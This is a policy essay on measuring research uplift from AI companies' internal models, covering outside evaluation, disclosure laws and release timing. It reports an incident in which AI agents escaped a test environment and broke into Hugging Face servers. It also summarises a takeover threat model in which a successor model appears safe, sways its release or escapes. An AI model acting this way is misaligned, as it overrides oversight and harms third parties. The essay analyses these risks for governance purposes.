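A company that ran the experiment alone could still mislead people by seeing the results and then choosing an outcome that favours its model, or by publishing results only from the launches that went well. It could prevent this by giving an outside evaluator the plan before drawing lots and letting the evaluator analyse the data.

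### The same tools for outside researchers

Outside researchers would need access to the model, the scaffold and inference compute to separate their effects. They could then randomly assign participants to different combinations and give everyone the same tasks. These invented results show the uplift from four combinations of model and scaffold, with inference compute held constant.

| | Public scaffold | Company scaffold |
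|---|---|---|
| Public model | 2.0x | 2.1x |
| Internal model | 2.6x | 3.12x |

Together, the company's internal model and scaffold raise uplift by a factor of 1.56. The scaffold adds only 5 percent with the public model but 20 percent with the internal one, perhaps because only the stronger model can manage a large group of helper agents. The internal model therefore raises uplift by a factor of 1.3 with the public scaffold and about 1.49 with the company's. A study that tested only the internal model through an API would not show this difference.

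Adding two levels of inference compute makes eight combinations. With 20 participants in each, working eight hours, the study would need 1,280 hours of work, or $192,000 in wages at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. If each of the 80 participants with the larger compute budget ran 50 agents for eight hours, at the $22.50 per agent-hour of Anthropic's safety project, compute would cost another $720,000. Few outside researchers could afford this, though a company easily could.

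Company staff could then do the same tasks with the full set of tools. Any remaining difference between their results and the outsiders' would come from the people, including how well they know the tools. The comparisons would then cover every factor in the gap except the difference between the test tasks and the company's real work. The company could reduce that difference by supplying old internal projects as test tasks once they no longer contained valuable secrets.

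Outsiders would need time to practise with an unfamiliar scaffold, because they might otherwise do badly and make it look less useful than it is to staff who have used it for months. The company would also have to give them the same version of the model that its staff use. With Fable 5, for example, the safeguards against outside work on model development could have switched some participants to a weaker model, so a fair test would need Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

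*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a far more radical version of this access. Under an AI Futures Project plan for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly, everyone could see roughly anything that any AI researcher could see, and run any experiment that any researcher could run. Outsiders could then measure uplift without a special agreement, but the two countries would first have to agree to the plan.

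### Secrets, security and goodwill

Companies have reason to keep some of this information private. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's assessment as protecting commercially valuable details that might help rivals speed up. That argument is strong for training methods and scaffold design, but much weaker for the average answer to a questionnaire or the result of a staggered launch. A rival would learn from those results how much AI helps, but not how to build better AI.

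Outside access also creates more targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes that attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

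To limit leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR (2026). These precautions are practical for a team of six but would be much harder to apply to the 160 participants in the eight-way study, who might have to work on company premises and computers.

Evaluators also depend on companies for continued access. METR acknowledges that, because of this, it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions in the Frontier Risk Report and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR refuses company funding, but this doesn't solve the problem, because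 access is worth more to METR than a fee would be.

Evaluators also depend on individual employees, whose position can be difficult, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

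Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

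The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reason to punish employees who carelessly share secrets, even with an evaluator it invited. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, employees may tell evaluators less, which would weaken an embedded assessment of uplift because it depends heavily on candid interviews. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing with the evaluators in advance on what employees may discuss and giving employees those rules in writing.

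## Disclosure rules and earlier release

Every arrangement in the previous section depends on a company agreeing to give outsiders access. A law could instead require companies to disclose how much their internal models help them, or companies could release models sooner so that anyone could test them. California, New York and the EU already have some rules about internal models, but none requires a company to tell anyone how much AI speeds up its research.

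### What three sets of rules require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published July 10, 2025, for companies that sign it |
| What a company reports about internal use | Summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | Nearly the same | How it has used a model, including to develop other models |
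| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | When a model goes on the market, with updates after material changes |
| Uplift figure required | No | No | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must assess catastrophic risks from using such models internally and send summaries of the assessments to the state. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts the summaries.

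The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evaded control, so faster research doesn't qualify by itself. A company might mention its research uplift to explain how soon a dangerous model could arrive, but its summary could be complete without it.

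The public would not see the figure anyway. California's public records law doesn't apply to the summaries, and the yearly report the state must publish from 2027 covers only safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal risk assessments. Lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

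The law protects some employees who report serious dangers, but only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This provision would not protect a researcher who gave an uplift figure to an outside evaluator such as METR.

SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise binding, because large developers must publish a safety framework and can face a penalty for breaking it. If a company promised in its framework to publish its uplift every quarter, it would have to keep that promise or amend the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

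New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures. The Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If this power covers the content of the summaries, the department might be able to ask for uplift figures without a new law.

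The EU code comes closest to covering uplift. Companies that sign it must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Their reports to the AI Office must also describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A company could meet this requirement by writing that its researchers use the model to code and analyse experiments, without saying how much faster they work.

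### Why internal models can escape the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in these rules and in a proposed US federal law: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of independent information.

The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a company puts a system into service, but it counts the company's own use as putting it into service. A model that helps build its successor is both a research project and a working tool, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies. The code is meant to close this loophole by covering a model's whole life cycle, but it requires detailed reports only when a company places a model on the market. If the model never reaches the market, the AI Office may receive only a general description of the company's safety procedures.

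The California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use. They require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but they do not define "extensively". Five researchers trying a model for a week would presumably not count, and a whole company relying on it for months presumably would, but the cases in between are unclear.

California's computing threshold creates another gap in disclosure. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which would put them outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic clarified that its count includes reinforcement learning, as the law's does, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on that post points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold.

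Better algorithms will widen this gap. If efficiency triples in a year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, matching a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today could take only about 0.7 × 10^26 next year. The state must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and the California Department of Technology invites comments on them on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

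The second gap comes from how often internal systems change. Staff can keep training an internal model, give it new tools and connect it to other models without any release to mark the change. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, yet the company could have judged each change too small to report. Quarterly summaries limit the delay, but at METR's estimate of 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's models gain about 7 points in a quarter, which is as large as the lead that its unreleased November model had over the best public one.

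Customers and journalists notice when a public model changes, but nobody outside the company sees a new internal one. The state laws require summaries rather than the underlying data, so regulators can't easily tell what has been left out, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for officials to check the summaries. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

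Some possible remedies would help with uplift. Regulators could require the data and methods behind each summary, or start a new assessment when a company starts using a model for a specified purpose, such as training its successor. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but a company could exceed it while doing harmless work or stay below it while doing important research.

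### Disclosures that would help correct an estimate

The most detailed proposal is *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026). They divide the information developers would disclose into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and recommend a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly. Most items are about safety, but several would help an outsider adjust an uplift estimate.

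| Item | Use in estimating uplift | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in ability from public models, and benchmark scores | Size of the internal model's lead | Testing takes effort, and details may reveal a coming release |
| Share of internal inference compute that each group of models uses | How much staff rely on the stronger models | Reveals strategy and could push rivals to race |
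| Types of task, and how long agents work without human direction | Which parts of research AI speeds up | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
| Share of changes to training code that an expert reviews | Whether human review limits the gain | May reveal weak oversight |
| Number and seniority of staff with access | Whether a gain applies to the whole company | Reveals details of internal security |

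Descriptions of safety measures, such as monitoring systems, reveal little about uplift, and detailed ones could help an attacker get around the measures. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing brief summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly recommends that companies disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for managing them, even for nonpublic models, without having to share everything, because transparency can conflict with security.

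An outsider would need the usage figures as well as the benchmark scores to estimate a company's uplift. Suppose, for example, that public tools give researchers an uplift of 2x and a new internal model gives 2.6x. If staff use the internal model for all their work, the company's uplift is 2.6x. If they use it for only half their work, measured by the hours the work would take without AI, and use public tools for the rest, the uplift is about 2.3x. In the second case, an outsider who knew only how good the model was would overestimate the company's uplift.

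The choice of unit also matters. If the internal model needs three times as much computing power per token as the public one and processes half the tokens, it accounts for 75 percent of the computing power. A company that reported only this figure would overstate how much its staff rely on the internal model.

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work inside a company, even if the public can use it too. This makes sense for safety, since a public model can also damage a company's training code, but it makes the gap harder to estimate. If staff did all their research with a public model, that model could account for nearly all the internal inference compute, even though the company would have no lead in models. Outsiders would need separate figures for released and unreleased models to estimate the gap.

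If companies won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items they consider useful and low-risk: how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, human review of training code, safety measures, and how the company monitors and responds to worrying behaviour. The first two would help outsiders estimate research uplift. The list leaves out inference compute, so outsiders would know how far ahead a model was but not how much staff used it.

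The full proposal does not list an uplift figure among its items, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* does. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published this guide in April 2026. It advises companies to report staff surveys of uplift, along with the wording of the questions, how they chose the respondents and how long people took to answer. It also recommends comparing how people alone, AI alone and people working with AI perform on the same research tasks.

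The guide also lists the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. In Anthropic's example, this fall would be 67 percent in an ordinary year and 96 percent in a year of doubled progress. The figure would help outsiders judge whether a company was near a threshold like Anthropic's, but not how much of the change was due to AI.

Delaney and colleagues also want companies to report sooner. They would give a company 14 days to submit a full update if a new internal model seriously undermines its earlier argument that its AI is safe. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24. If the rule had applied from that day, the update would have been due by March 10, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model. However, the update would have gone to a regulator, and the public might have received only a redacted summary.

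Companies have begun to publish some related figures voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first doesn't measure uplift, but it would help show which tasks still depend on people.

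One company's disclosure can also encourage another's. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss over time and proposed that AI companies use such figures to set common limits on progress. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Charnock and colleagues worry that rivals might race if they learn that a company is shifting computing power to internal research. Uplift figures could also prompt a race, but in this case the rival shared its own data and discussed how to pace development.

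### The argument for releasing models sooner

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, argues that companies shouldn't delay a model's public release unless they also slow its development and internal use. The author's main worry is that an AI, or a small group of people controlling one, could take over.

The argument starts with a company's staff using an internal model to automate research, including work that helps create a more capable successor. If the internal model has harmful goals, it may pass them on. A safety test just before the successor's release could then come too late, because the successor might be able to appear safe, influence the release decision or escape. Delaying the release doesn't address the company's earlier use of an untrustworthy model for research.

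When companies delay a release, the public and governments also have less time to react to new abilities, fewer people benefit from them, and outside safety researchers have to study weaker models. The author thinks giving only a few selected partners access would leave most of these problems unsolved.

For models that can automate most or all AI research, the post suggests that companies release them publicly before using them for their own research. This would remove the release lag but slow the company's research. Suppose a new model would multiply research output by 1.3 and the company needs six weeks to prepare the release. By waiting, it would lose about 23 percent of its potential output over that time, or roughly seven working days' worth. A rival that didn't wait would gain an advantage.

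The current disclosure rules may encourage companies to delay releases. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a company makes a new frontier model available to others, but not when only its own staff use it. The AI Futures post lists this requirement among the rules that could delay releases. Quarterly reports on internal models would avoid the problem, since a company would have to submit them whether or not it released anything.

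### The case for delay

The strongest reason to delay release is the risk of misuse. Delaney and colleagues explain that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself. Anthropic feared that wide access would lead to more attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Giving the model to defenders first lets them fix flaws before attackers have the same help.

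The AI Futures author thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level was low. But a wave of cyberattacks could do a lot of harm without being a global catastrophe, so this argument doesn't fully answer Anthropic's concern. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but finds the effect over the next one to five years unclear, since a wider range of defenders could also use a public model. The case for delay is probably stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, because they are harder to defend against.

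Rivals could also use a newly released model for their own research or train their models on its outputs, which would speed up AI progress generally. The author thinks this may be the biggest drawback of early release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

One compromise is to release the model with safeguards that block both dangerous requests and frontier AI development work, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This narrows the gap more for most programmers than for people who train language models.

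Even if a company released a model immediately and without safeguards, outsiders would not have the company's scaffold, private data or computing budget. Researchers would also need time to run a study, and the company might develop another model in the meantime.

A company that has good reason to withhold a model can still publish how much the model helps its staff. Attackers can't use an uplift figure to break into a computer, and rivals can't train a model on it. Publishing the figure would give governments and the public some of the warning that the AI Futures author wants them to have, though it would not give outsiders the practical benefits of early release.

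The published uplift figure would not need frequent updates. If uplift keeps growing at the 3.7 percent a month that METR's survey implies, staff uplift would be about 12 percent above the last published figure after three months. A model that caused a large jump would need its own update.

The figure would be useful only if published with the question, the number of respondents, the date, and the same people's answer for the best public model. Anthropic published the 4x estimate for Mythos Preview but not its poll result for Opus 4.6. Publishing that result would have revealed nothing about how to build either model.
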